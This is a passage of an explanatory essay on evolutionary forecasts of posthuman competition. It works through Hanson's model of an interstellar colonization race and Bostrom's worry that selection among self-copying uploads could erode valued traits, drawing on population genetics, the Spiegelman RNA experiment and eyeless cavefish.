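# Evolutionary forecasts of posthuman competition: Hanson's cosmic commons and Bostrom's eudaemonic agents

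## Natural selection without genes

Evolutionary forecasts of posthuman competition are arguments about which kinds of minds and societies would remain after a long period of unregulated rivalry. These minds descend from human minds or are built by humans, but they may end up very unlike people. The arguments apply a principle from biology, that types leaving more copies of themselves than others come to fill the population, whether or not anyone wanted that.

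In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled the settlement of other stars as a race for the cosmic commons, the unowned resources of space. Only the colonists who spread fastest stay at the front, so their habits prevail there. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered competition among minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. He argued that it could eliminate what he called eudaemonic agents, those that remain conscious and keep doing things worth enjoying for their own sake.

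Hanson predicted how colonists would behave if certain assumptions held, and he presented those assumptions as one reasonable set among several. Bostrom wanted to weaken the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, and he wrote that he was not claiming his scenarios would come true. Both arguments apply natural selection far outside biology, and whether it still works there depends on what it requires.

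### Three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory of natural selection to three conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The members of a population must differ (variation). Those differences must affect how many survive and reproduce (differences in fitness, the average number of copies or descendants a type leaves relative to its competitors). Offspring must resemble their parents in the features that matter (inheritance). While all three conditions hold, the population evolves.

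The list does not include genes, and Lewontin said that the resemblance between parent and offspring could also be cultural. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that regards high fertility as a blessing, opposes birth control, and averages nine children per woman. If children learn such a belief from their parents, it can spread without a gene for it.

Natural selection does not require scarcity either, which is more surprising, because Darwin got the idea from Malthus's writing on overpopulation. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Selection still occurs if one strain divides faster, because its share of the population rises.

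The conditions also don't restrict what the competing things are. Lewontin replaced "individual" with "population" and the scheme still worked, and he thought it applied to anything from molecules to ecosystems. But he complained in the same pages that biologists had plenty of theory about selection on these other units and almost no direct evidence for it. His complaint is over fifty years old, but it is still a good warning. It is easy to show that colonies or firms *could* evolve by selection, but that doesn't show that selection on them is strong enough to matter.

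### The gene's-eye view

The gene's-eye view explains evolved traits in terms of which variants of a gene leave the most copies of themselves. George Williams pointed out in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that bodies die and sexual reproduction breaks up every combination of genes, while a single gene can last for ages as a series of copies. The effects of selection can accumulate only in something that lasts. Williams used this point to argue against biologists who explained traits as good for the species.

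William Hamilton had shown two years earlier how a gene could spread even if it left its carrier with fewer offspring. A gene that inclines an animal to help a relative spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *r* is the relatedness between the two, roughly the chance that the relative has the same gene through shared descent. For full siblings *r* is one half. If a helper gives up one offspring so that its full sister can have three more, the gene spreads because *rb* is 1.5 and *c* is 1.

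Richard Dawkins supplied the terms "replicator" and "vehicle", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) explains. A replicator is any entity of which copies exist or will exist. A vehicle is the thing, usually a body, that houses replicators and works to propagate them. The DNA in a chicken's egg is a replicator, but the chicken is not, because chickens do not copy themselves whole. Selection works on what Dawkins called "active" replicators, which influence their own chances of propagation. Here, "replicator" will mean only the active kind, something that leaves copies and whose features affect how many.

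Genes for helping relatives benefit at least those relatives, but other genes spread while only doing harm. Normally each chromosome of a pair has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg, but some variants get into more than half of them, which biologists call segregation distortion. Lewontin describes a case in house mice, where certain genes kill or sterilize any animal that inherits two copies. These genes persist, apparently because the sperm that carry them survive better in males with one copy. In a small population, such a gene can become universal and drive the population extinct.

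The mice also show that selection at one level can hold back selection at another. Selection among sperm favors the gene, but selection among mice works against it, and the balance between the two determines how common it gets. Lewontin expected to find distorters in nature only where selection at another level opposes them, because an unopposed distorter would already have replaced every alternative.

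"Fitter" does not mean "better", either for the carrier or for anyone else. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good result. Philosophers of biology still disagree about whether genes, organisms or groups are the real units of selection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies four different questions mixed together in the dispute. The forecasts require Lewontin's conditions to hold for whatever is competing, but they do not require this dispute to be settled.

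### The arithmetic of a small disadvantage

With two types, the speed of selection fits on one line. Let *p* be the share of the population that belongs to the first type, and let *s* be the difference between the two types' growth rates. Then

dp/dt = s p(1 − p)

This is the replicator equation for two types. The product p(1 − p) is largest when the types are equally common and close to zero when either is rare, so a takeover starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and slows down again. The odds, p/(1 − p), behave more simply. They change by the same proportion in every generation:

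p(t)/(1 − p(t)) = e^(st) × p(0)/(1 − p(0))

If 99.9% of a population has a trait that reduces its bearers' fitness by 1% per generation (*s* = −0.01), the trait's share will fall to 0.1% in about 1,380 generations. Over that time, the odds that a member has the trait fall from 999:1 to 1:999, a factor of 999 squared, or about a million. The natural logarithm of that factor is 13.8, and dividing it by 0.01 gives the number of generations.

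The trait declines very little for a long time. It falls only from 99.9% to 99% in the first 230 generations and reaches one half after about 690. The second half of the decline follows the same pattern in reverse, bringing the trait to 0.1% after about 690 more generations.

How long 1,380 generations take depends on the length of a generation. At 25 years each, they take about 34,500 years, several times the length of recorded history. Programs that copied themselves once a day would go through them in under four years. Selection of 1% is also weak. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which one kind of pollen outdoes another by 2.7 to 1 at fertilization. That advantage alone would cut the losing gene's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations.

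The equation's main assumption is that *s* stays constant, and a steady 1% penalty across more than a thousand generations is a lot to assume about any future economy. Lewontin thought that fitness commonly, and perhaps as a rule, depends on what the rest of the population is like. If a trait becomes advantageous once it is rare, its share stops falling and the trait survives. The equation also assumes a population large enough for luck to average out, and perfect copying (the geneticist George Price's more general equation has a term for copying errors). Finally, *p* is a share, so a type can lose share for ever while its numbers grow, like the slower bacteria in the broth.

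### What happens to unused parts

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) held conditions steady in a laboratory for *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA. In the wild, that RNA has to encode a protein coat and part of the enzyme that copies it. Mills and colleagues put the RNA in a test tube with the enzyme and the raw materials for new RNA, and asked what would happen to it if it only had to multiply as fast as possible.

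The first reaction ran for 20 minutes at 35°C. The experimenters then moved 0.02 millilitres of the mixture, about a twelfth, into a fresh tube to start the next reaction, and they repeated this 74 times. Molecules that finished copying early were more numerous in the transferred drop. To maintain this selection for fast copying, the experimenters shortened the reactions in steps from 20 minutes to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5.

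The RNA could no longer infect bacteria after the fourth transfer, well before the first cut in reaction time. By the 74th transfer, the molecule had lost 83% of its genome. The short version built up RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original, and since each molecule was only 17% as long, new molecules appeared about 15 times as fast.

Retellings tend to exaggerate how much the genome shrank. Mills and colleagues measured 17% of it remaining. Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, writes that it shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations, and the review *Viruses and Evolution* gives a reduction from 4,217 to 218. Either would leave about 5%.

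Sotala's essay also uses the RNA to illustrate Bostrom's scenarios, in which competition strips away human traits once the constraints that make them useful are removed. The analogy is good up to a point. The RNA kept the stretch that the copying enzyme recognizes rather than losing parts at random, and Mills and colleagues noted that random fragments of the virus could not complete the copying process. The RNA also did not have to provide for its own replication. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the enzyme does the replicating, and the experimenters provided the enzyme.

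The result also depended on the environment in the tube. Spiegelman's group later repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders the copying of RNA. After 25 rounds, according to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the RNA had acquired three mutations and resisted the chemical better than its ancestor had. Selection had removed features the RNA didn't use in the first environment, and it added resistance in the second. Anyone who wants to apply the experiment to minds has to say which of a mind's features would go unused in the future, and the RNA results don't show that.

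Cavefish are the usual example from outside the laboratory. The Mexican tetra has eyes in rivers but has lost them in caves, so the energy saved by losing them can be estimated from the fish that still have them. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated how much oxygen the eyes and the visual parts of the brain consume, as National Geographic's *How This Cave-Dwelling Fish Lost Its Eyes to Evolution* (2015) describes. Vision took 15% of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body. A year earlier, in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), the same researchers had found a larger saving. Cave fish have no daily cycle in their metabolism, which alone reduces their energy use by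 27% compared with surface fish.

In Lund University's *Large eyes come at a high cost*, Moran said that the fish lost their eyes "without a doubt" because of the energy that eyes use. The measurements show that eyes use a lot of oxygen, but not that this reduces the number of surviving offspring. Even a small effect on offspring could explain the loss, though. If cave fish without eyes had only 1% more surviving young, eyelessness would spread from 0.1% of the population to 99.9% in roughly 1,380 generations, by the earlier calculation run in reverse.

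The rival explanation does not depend on saving energy. In the dark, a mutation that damages the eye does no harm, so selection does not remove it, and such mutations accumulate. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, conclude that both processes most likely contributed. They add that cavefish embryos begin to grow eyes, which then degenerate, so the fish probably save energy by not maintaining eyes rather than by not building them. It is also unclear how scarce food is in the caves. Charles Breder, who knew them well, doubted that it was scarce, although darkness makes food harder to find.

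The explanation that cave animals lose their eyes to save energy looks even weaker for cave-dwelling electric fish of the genus *Eigenmannia*. These fish lost their eyes but kept their electric sense, even though generating an electric field can take up to a quarter of their energy budget. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that food cannot be very scarce for them and that their eyes probably went through neutral change.

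For the forecasts, this means that a trait that uses many resources may disappear for some other reason. A trait that uses none can also be lost if nothing depends on it and copying is imperfect.

### From genes to goals

Economists had used selection to explain preferences before Hanson applied it to interstellar colonization, and he cites two papers that did so. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart asked which tastes last when family lines compete under Malthusian conditions, with population growing until income falls to subsistence. Each line passes down its tastes. Lines whose tastes lead them to leave fewer descendants shrink as a share of the population, and after enough generations most people have the tastes that kept their ancestors numerous.

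The model in Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) has no heirs either. Its competitors are investors, and the quantity that grows is their wealth. An investor who follows the same rule from year to year meets the inheritance condition without having children, and the investor's share of total wealth takes the place of *p*. Among investors who save at the same rate, those whose wealth has the highest average logarithmic growth rate end up holding the market's wealth.

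That differs from the highest average return. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. One gambler bets half of her wealth on heads at every toss, and another bets a fifth of his. Her expected gain is 10% a toss and his is 4%. But a win and a loss together leave her with three quarters of what she had, and over a long run her wealth shrinks by about 3.3% a toss while his grows by about 2%. He almost certainly ends up with nearly all of their combined wealth. Neither gambler has to understand why, and her strategy may be sensible for someone who cares only about the average return. Selection favors the strategies that compound wealth fastest, which may not be what the strategists were trying to achieve.

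Hanson uses the same kind of reasoning about his colonization race. His colonists begin with varied goals, or goals that can change, and enough independence to act on them. He then looks for a selection effect, a pattern that arises because types lacking some feature have dropped out of the observed group, in this case the colonists still at the frontier. The method is attractive because it requires no knowledge of what advanced civilizations are like initially. However, it requires selection to have gone on long enough, and it describes only those who remain in the group.

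Bostrom explicitly stretches the idea further, using "reproductive success" in his chapter to cover biological reproduction, the duplication of minds and the spread of forms of organization.

### Uploads

The minds he considers are mostly uploads, which run on a computer by emulating a scanned human brain. In Bostrom's outline of this hypothetical procedure, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices at high resolution, and use software to rebuild a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections. A large enough computer would then run the map using models of how neurons behave. Hanson later called such minds "ems", short for emulations.

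Uploads would fit Lewontin's conditions better than animals do. Scans of different people would differ, and some uploads would be keener to copy themselves than others, or better able to pay for the hardware. Inheritance would be close to perfect, because each copy would keep everything the original had learned and decided up to the moment of copying. If an upload resolved to give up its hobbies and work longer hours, copies made afterwards would start with the same resolution. Animals can pass on goals only through genes or upbringing, and much is lost in the process.

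The copies would also need no childhood. Bostrom thought that a population of uploads might double in days or less, so selection that takes tens of thousands of years in people might take a few years in uploads. All of this assumes that uploads are free to copy themselves and that they bear the costs and keep the gains. As Bostrom stresses, laws and customs help determine which types are fit. A rule that allowed every upload the same number of copies would remove most of the differences in fitness.

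Hanson and Bostrom developed these ideas in parallel and in contact with each other. Hanson first wrote about the economics of uploading in "What If Uploads Come First", published in *Extropy* magazine in 1994. His colonization paper is dated July 1, 1998, and he credits as its starting point Carl Feynman's remark that a selection effect might determine how colonists at the frontier eventually behave. Bostrom was circulating a draft of his own argument by May 2001. In 2002 he published a list of existential risks that included the erosion of human potential and values by evolution. The full chapter appeared in 2004 in Charles Tandy's edited volume *Death and Anti-Death*. Hanson thanks Bostrom for comments on the 1998 paper, and Bostrom thanks Hanson for comments on the chapter.

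## Hanson's model of a colonization race

Hanson wrote *Burning the Cosmic Commons* with the search for alien civilizations in mind. Astronomers had carefully studied where planets form and what interstellar travel would require, but he thought they relied on intuition to guess what advanced societies would choose to do. Some of their guesses, like Hanson's model, were selection arguments. Michael Papagiannis expected the limits of growth to eliminate civilizations that kept expanding materially, leaving the galaxy to "highly ethical and spiritual" ones. Carl Sagan and William Newman reasoned that warlike societies destroy themselves once they have the weapons to do so, and that the societies that survive long enough to colonize the galaxy are therefore the least aggressive.

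Those arguments concern who survives at home. Hanson was interested in who would be at the outer edge of settlement after a long expansion.

Hanson posted the first version of the paper on March 17, 1998, to the Extropians list, an email forum for people interested in technologies that might transform humanity, and he was still defending it there in late 2000. Hanson (1999), in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, told the list that *Icarus*, a journal of planetary science, had the paper at "revise & resubmit". It apparently never came out there, and Hanson's curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists it under "other", apart from his peer-reviewed and edited work. The cover is dated July 1998, but Hanson probably kept revising the paper after that. The surviving text thanks the participants of an economics seminar at the University of West Virginia, where Hanson (2000), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons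 Talk*, reported that he had just spoken.

### What the model assumes

Hanson pictured space as nearly empty except for oases, resource-rich places such as stars. A craft called a seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds toward oases farther out. The leading edge is the outermost front of this process.

Nobody owns an oasis until a seed lands there, and whoever lands first keeps it. To enforce claims to unsettled stars, an authority would have to catch craft traveling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, without being able to travel faster than light itself. Hanson (2000), in *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, called settlers who slip out ahead of an official program "sooners". By the time the police arrive, they have left for the next place. The light-speed limit matters to the argument mainly because it makes claims hard to enforce. Elsewhere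 in the same email thread, Hanson wrote that the model did not need light to be the speed limit, only that faster seeds require more resources.

The model needs colonists with varied goals and the freedom to act on them, and descendants who keep their ancestors' preferences. Together with the differences in speed, these meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The process also takes many generations, so any rival wave of colonists must start far enough away to allow time for them. Hanson did not think the distances had to be enormous, citing a 1984 computer simulation by William Bainbridge in which selection effects appeared even over fairly small scales.

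Hanson's model assumes that technology stays fixed. He defended this assumption, which sounds like the model's least plausible, by arguing that physics sets limits on technology and that, at present rates of progress, people should come very close to those limits within a thousand years. That is very little time for a wave crossing the cosmos. Inventions made near the center don't harm the model if they are broadcast outward at light speed, because every colonist gets them. Small improvements that turn up at random along the wave don't matter either. A large breakthrough that one group of pioneers made and kept to itself would be a problem for the model.

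The remaining assumptions keep the mathematics manageable. Oases are alike, and both they and the dust between them are evenly spread. Seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighboring oases. Each seed is aimed at one oasis, and if that oasis is already taken, the seed is too weak to go on to another.

### Counting seeds

A colony's success depends on how many of its seeds arrive somewhere, which Hanson calls generational growth:

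G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A(bx))

*T* is the time from one landing to the next, and *x* is the distance a seed flies. At speed *v* the flight takes *x*/*v*, so the colony has *s* = *T* − *x*/*v* years to grow before it launches. After that time, it has resources *R*(*s*) available for seeds, excluding the fixed amount needed to build a launcher. Each additional seed requires resources *C*, so the colony can launch *R*/*C* seeds.

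Most seeds will not survive the trip. *A* is the number a colony has to launch for one to arrive on average, and *b* measures how quickly the hazards of space destroy seeds. A tougher seed has a lower *b* but takes more resources to build. If the same fraction of the surviving seeds is lost in each light-year, *A* is e^(bx), where *x* is the distance travelled, so *A* grows exponentially with distance. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) derives the same form from the physics of dust. A probe with cross-section σ that travels a distance *L* through dangerous dust of density ρ has a probability e^(−σLρ) of avoiding every impact, so the sender needs about e^(σLρ) probes to get one through.

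If *G* is 2, each colony founds two more and the population doubles every generation. If *G* is below 1, the line dies out. This holds at the very front, where every oasis is still open. Farther back, some seeds reach oases that are already occupied.

### Why the front only breaks even

A line of colonists that moves *x* light-years every *T* years advances at speed *x*/*T*. The line that stays at the front is the one that solves this problem:

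maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Suppose that colonists at the front had *G* = 1.3, so that their numbers grew by 30% a generation. Some of them could leave a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and, as their descendants multiplied, become the new front. The same thing can happen again until nobody has any surplus growth left to convert into speed. Colonists who let *G* fall below 1 pull ahead for a few generations but then die out. A stable front therefore has *G* = 1, which means that on average one of the seeds a colony launches founds another colony, however many it launches.

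Nobody has to want this. Colonists are free to use their surplus for larger families or anything else, but those who do fall behind the front.

The speed of the front, *w*, follows from the same problem. At the best strategy, a slightly longer cycle with a proportionally longer flight must leave *G* unchanged. An extra year of growth raises ln *G* by (ln R)′, the colony's current growth rate. An extra light-year lowers it by b(ln A)′, the mortality per light-year, and also by (ln R)′/v, because a longer flight within the same cycle leaves less time to grow. Setting the gain from one extra year equal to the loss from *w* extra light-years gives

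1/w = 1/v + b(ln A)′/(ln R)′

Each side is in years per light-year of advance. The first term on the right is time in flight. The second is the time a colony must spend growing to replace the seeds destroyed in traveling one more light-year. Since the second term is positive, the front always moves more slowly than the seeds.

### An example with invented numbers

Hanson left *R*, *C* and *A* as abstract functions because nobody knew what they were. In October 2000 he asked the list whether anyone good at engineering would work out first estimates. The figures below only illustrate how the parts of the model fit together and are not forecasts.

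Let R = (s/100 years)³ and C = 1, so that a colony has the resources for one seed after a century and eight after two centuries. Let mortality be 0.3 per light-year, which destroys about 26% of the remaining seeds in each light-year, and let seeds fly at half the speed of light (*c*). Then *G* = 1 means (s/100)³ = e^(0.3x), or x = 10 ln(s/100). The colonists want to take as few years as possible per light-year, so they minimize s/x + 2. This is smallest when ln(s/100) = 1, so *s* = 100e, or about 272 years.

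| Hop (light-years) | Years of growth | Seeds launched | Speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 4.5 | 0.029c |
| 10 | 272 | 20 | 0.034c |
| 15 | 448 | 90 | 0.031c |
| 20 | 739 | 403 | 0.026c |

Every row satisfies *G* = 1, but only colonists who make hops of 10 light-years stay at the front. They grow for 272 years, launch 20 seeds and lose 19 of them. The surviving seed flies for 20 years, so the full cycle takes 292 years. The general formula gives the same speed, since each light-year requires 2 years of flight and 0.3/0.011, or about 27, years of growth.

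Now suppose that some colonists spend a tenth of their resources on something else, such as art or comfort. If they keep to the same timetable, they launch 18 seeds where the others launch 20. Their *G* is 0.9, and after 22 generations their line has shrunk to less than a tenth of its former size. They can avoid that by staying about 282 years, long enough to produce the full 20 seeds, but then they advance at 0.033c, about 3% more slowly than the front. When the front has covered 10,000 light-years, after some 292,000 years, they are about 320 light-years behind, and other colonists have had first choice of every oasis for the next 32 hops.

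The 3% depends heavily on the mortality figure. With mortality a hundred times lower, at 0.003 per light-year, the best hop is 1,000 light-years long. Colonists still grow for 272 years, but they then spend 2,000 years in flight, and the front moves at 0.44c. Diverting a tenth of resources slows the front by only 0.4%, or about 43 light-years in 10,000, and the front covers those 10,000 light-years in ten generations instead of a thousand. Sandberg raises the same issue, noting that the model's short hops give selection many generations to work in, whereas probes that fly straight to distant galaxies have few, and competition among their senders might lead to different strategies. Whether selection would be strong at a real frontier depends on how dangerous the flight is, which is one of the functions Hanson asked for.

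### Hard seeds and late departures

Hanson found that colonists at the front line would put far more resources into each seed to make it tougher. With constant mortality, he writes, a trillion plain seeds are worth a million seeds that penetrate twice as far, and those are worth a thousand that penetrate twice as far again. *A* is an exponential, so halving the mortality rate reduces it to its square root, and the square root of a trillion is a million. In the example, where colonists launch 20 seeds for each survivor, they could use up to about 4.5 times the resources per seed to halve mortality and still break even on the same timetable. If the improvement took no extra resources, the best hop would double to 20 light-years and the front would almost double its speed, to 0.064c. By comparison, raising the speed of flight from 0.5c to 0.9c makes the front only 3% faster, because the colonists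 spend most of their time growing.

Hanson's equation implies that the best trade-off between cost and hardness has an elasticity of at least the natural logarithm of *A*, the total mortality factor. His text mistakenly says at least *A* itself. In the example, the logarithm is 3, so colonists should accept a 3% rise in cost for a 1% cut in mortality. Using *A* would have them accept a 20% rise. The claim about a trillion seeds does not depend on this error.

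In the model, a colony at the front launches seeds only once its growth has begun to slow. With constant mortality, the distance at which it can expect one seed to survive depends on the logarithm of the number launched. If growth stayed exponential, each further year at the oasis would add the same distance, and the initial delay and the resources used for the launcher would be spread over a longer hop, so it would always be better to wait. In the example, the best time to launch is when the current growth rate has fallen to the average logarithmic rate since landing, about 1.1% a year.

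Hanson concludes from this that if the earliest colonists roughly follow the strategies that selection will later favor, our descendants should not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth slows down. Over history, growth has sped up. The assumption about the earliest colonists is a strong one, since selection has not yet acted on the first people to leave. Hanson also gave a simpler argument on the list for waiting, which is that resources spent on leaving before technological progress peaks probably earn less than resources that stay and grow with the solar economy.

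Hanson models a colony that starts on the best local material, such as a well-lit asteroid of good composition, and moves to poorer material as the best runs out. The colony should reinvest everything while its capital grows faster than delay reduces the value of a launch, then put everything into seeds once growth drops below that rate. If the rate at which delay reduces value is slowly falling, the colony should keep back a little capital, but it still launches almost all its seeds together.

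### Behind the front

Seeds do not land exactly where and when their senders planned, and some fall behind by chance. Since most of the colonized universe will eventually lie far behind the front, Hanson was especially interested in what those colonists would do. To model them he adds a term *Q*, the chance that a seed finds an unoccupied oasis at the end of its flight. (The glossary at the end of the paper has this the wrong way round, as the chance of landing at an oasis that somebody has already colonized. The equations work only with the first meaning.) The value *U* of a landing at distance *r* from the origin and time *t* is then

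U(r, t) = max G · Q · U(r + x, t + T)

where colonists choose the flight distance, the length of the cycle, and the speed and hardness of the seeds. A landing is valuable because of the landings it leads to, and those are valuable because of the ones after them.

*Q* depends on how crowded the region is and on how well seeds can tell which oases are free. Let *P* be the fraction of oases already occupied, and let ε be the chance that an occupied oasis looks open, divided by the chance that an open one does. Then

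(1 − Q)/Q = ε P/(1 − P)

If 90% of oases are taken, a seed that chooses blindly (ε = 1) has a 10% chance of finding a free one. If occupied oases look open only a tenth as often as free ones (ε = 0.1), the chance rises to about 53%. So as a region fills up, colonists put more resources into finding out which oases are still free, and also accept kinds of oasis that the leaders passed over.

Hanson's main results for this region assume that the expansion settles into a traveling wave, a pattern that keeps its shape as it moves outward. He says the model may approach one, as many similar equations do, but he does not prove it.

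In a traveling wave, each generation on average falls further behind the front and grows in number. Later generations stay longer at their oases and care less about getting ahead. If seed hardness is fixed, they launch more seeds, at lower speeds and over shorter distances. One would expect most of these changes where getting ahead matters less and free oases are harder to find.

Hanson concludes that colonists would have infinite patience for any investment whose returns keep up with the colonization wave. They would wait a million years for a payoff at the front, but would discount anything that pays off at home. At the front of the illustrative wave, a landing one year later is worth 1.1% less to a colonist, and a landing one light-year farther out is worth 38% more. The two effects cancel for a landing that is one year later and 0.034 light-years farther out.

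Colonists behind the front can differ only so much from those at the front. The equation for 1/*w* holds all along the wave, and it implies a minimum growth rate at launch for a given wave speed, lowest possible mortality and top seed speed. Colonists have no use for resources that grow more slowly than that. Some good oases also stay empty, because looking for free ones stops being worthwhile long before every oasis is full. For instance, if a colony can never launch more than a thousand seeds, its line cannot last where the chance of finding a free oasis is below one in a thousand.

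People who stay at an oasis after the main exodus still have their ancestors' preferences. If the launch has slowed local growth, they want to leave as soon as they can. Hanson (2001) summarized the result in *Fourteen Wild Ideas*, writing that colonists would grow as fast as possible and then leave, "taking everything of portable value with them."

The numerical example cannot describe colonists behind the front, because it uses constant mortality. Hanson noticed that with exactly constant mortality, these colonists always do better to fly on to a less crowded region than to land, so nobody ever lands. He took this nonsensical result to mean that his treatment of risk fails in that case. In the traveling wave, seeds land only where mortality rises with distance.

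### Genes for colonist behavior

The paper uses the gene's-eye view most clearly in that treatment of risk. The equation for *U* makes colonists risk-neutral, so they value one certain landing as much as a 1% chance of a hundred landings. Most people don't feel that way about their own lives or their children's. Hanson justifies the assumption by considering the risk to a gene instead of the risk to a colonist. He supposes that many widely separated seeds carry "copies of any one "gene" coding for colonist behavior", where a "gene" is any inherited disposition, whether or not it involves DNA. A single seed either arrives or is lost, but the losses average out across thousands of seeds. The disposition that leaves the most copies on average will spread, even if it makes its carriers take terrible risks.

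As Hanson notes, the averaging works only when the risks are independent. He gives two examples of risks that are not, a gamma-ray burst that sterilizes a whole region and a collision with a wave of colonists from elsewhere. When a disaster strikes every copy at once, the disposition with the highest average can still go extinct, much as the bolder gambler in the earlier coin-tossing example almost certainly ends up poorer. Hanson did not model such risks and listed attitudes toward risk among the topics for later work.

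Hanson was franker on the list about what else selection might remove. In the same October 2000 thread, he described the front as a stable and stupid environment, in which colonists have to deal only with variations in the density of dead matter ahead of them. Adaptability is worth the resources it uses when surroundings change or contain rivals that adapt, and neither is true there. If seeds are small, he wrote, selection might remove resource-intensive features such as sexual reproduction and "a memory of human desires". Spiegelman's RNA lost its unused genes in much the same way.

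But Hanson's condition about size is important, because extra information adds little to the resources a large seed needs. Suppose a memory of human desires took up a thousandth of a colony's resources. By the example's arithmetic, colonists who kept it would fall about 3 light-years behind in every 10,000, less than a third of one hop. If they kept pace with the front instead, their line would still have more than a third of its numbers after a thousand generations.

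### What the paper leaves open

Hanson thought the model's most serious omission was the possibility of slower waves. The first colonists pass over whatever grows too slowly for them, and others with different preferences could follow and live on it. These later colonists might come from the same origin or descend from first-wave colonists whose preferences had changed. A second wave that starts from the same place and moves at less than 79% of the first wave's speed will have reached less than half the volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance and 0.79 cubed is 0.49. Hanson thought predictions that ignore such a wave might still be reasonable, provided that the first wave has not met colonists from elsewhere. When Hal Finney, a regular on the list, suggested a second wave specialized for what the first left behind, Hanson agreed and added that there might be a third and a fourth.

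Other list members thought this undermined the whole idea. Eugene Leitl argued that evolution continues after the front has passed. Running no longer brings any benefit there, so the runners' descendants should adapt to staying put, or slower and better-adapted successors will overwhelm them. David Blenkinsop called the proposal "utter nonsense", because some people could rush to the frontier while others stayed home. Hanson answered that life probably does fill every niche eventually, and that the question is how long this takes. He argued that colonizing the universe requires enough variation to produce people who leave and keep going, and then enough variation among their descendants to produce people who stop. He guessed that most of the settlers would come from slower waves.

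Leitl's objection exposes a weakness in Hanson's account of the stragglers. They hurry because their ancestors at the front did, but by Hanson's own results their descendants on average fall further behind. Selection at the front no longer acts on them, so they keep hurrying only as long as they inherit the trait faithfully. Leitl suggested in 1998 that mutation would turn some pioneers into "squatters". In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) called the idea plausible, but said that he had not modeled it and that it was unclear how much such beings would mutate. The paper lists selection-induced drift in preferences among its open problems. Such changes would affect the model's description of everything behind the leading edge, but not its results for the edge itself.

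Coordination is the other large gap. Finney doubted that intelligent beings would start such a race on purpose, and asked why the agency that launched the first colonies could not lock its principles into all the later ones. Another list member, Samantha Atkins, asked why anyone assumed that advanced beings would have no compassion. Hanson replied that what mattered was the "ability to coordinate and commit", not intelligence, foresight or compassion. He compared colonists to firms that try to fix prices. Each firm gains if they all charge more, but each also gains by secretly selling for less, and even clever, well-funded managers usually fail to stop this. A single colonizing agency might well assign property rights and take its time. But to keep control after some colonists had broken away, it would have to project force farther and faster than they could spread, which he found hard to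 imagine.

Hanson's answer deals with enforcement after colonists have broken away, but Finney was asking about designing colonists before they leave. If the agency could build colonists whose values do not change, the variation the model depends on would never appear. The paper assumes that variation from the start, so it cannot show whether anyone could prevent it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed that the race might constrain only some of the colonists. They might compete for speed at the borders of large regions and leave the interiors untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but he said that finding out would require a model.

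It is hard to judge how confident Hanson was in the whole picture. His model offered one explanation of the "Great Silence", the absence of any sign of aliens. *Fourteen Wild Ideas* includes the claim that aliens once had a colony near here and left in a hurry. The list is subtitled "Five Of Which Are True!", and Hanson wrote there that at least a third of the fourteen ideas were likely true.

Hanson does not call the race good or bad in the paper. In the conclusion, he compares the expansion to a wildfire crossing the cosmic commons, "turning most easy kindling into a residue of charcoal and ash" and leaving the slow-burning trunks mostly alone. He uses the image to describe which resources colonists would take and which they would leave, though it sounds like a condemnation. He came closer to judging the race much later, in a comment thread on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A reader compared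 the colonists to American homesteaders, who rushed to claim land under the Homestead Acts. The reply, evidently Hanson's, was that early homesteaders also built infrastructure that helped those who came after them, so it is hard to tell whether they arrived too soon. The colonization race, by contrast, involves little infrastructure or innovation, and in that case, according to the reply, "it does look like the race induces overly fast colonization."

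## How much a colonization race would destroy

A colonization race that uses up only the most accessible resources may do little lasting harm if something later grows in the regions it passed through. In Hanson's 1998 model very little does, because nearly everyone left behind is trying to catch up. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, his chapter for a 2008 book about the world a million years from now, revises this part of the model. The colonists at the front still live as hard a life as most wild animals and devote few resources to luxuries, although Hanson thinks they could find "value, nobility, and happiness" in it. But he now expects the interior to fill up, and a tiny amount of behavior that selection failed to remove would determine what fills it.

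### Colonists who stay put

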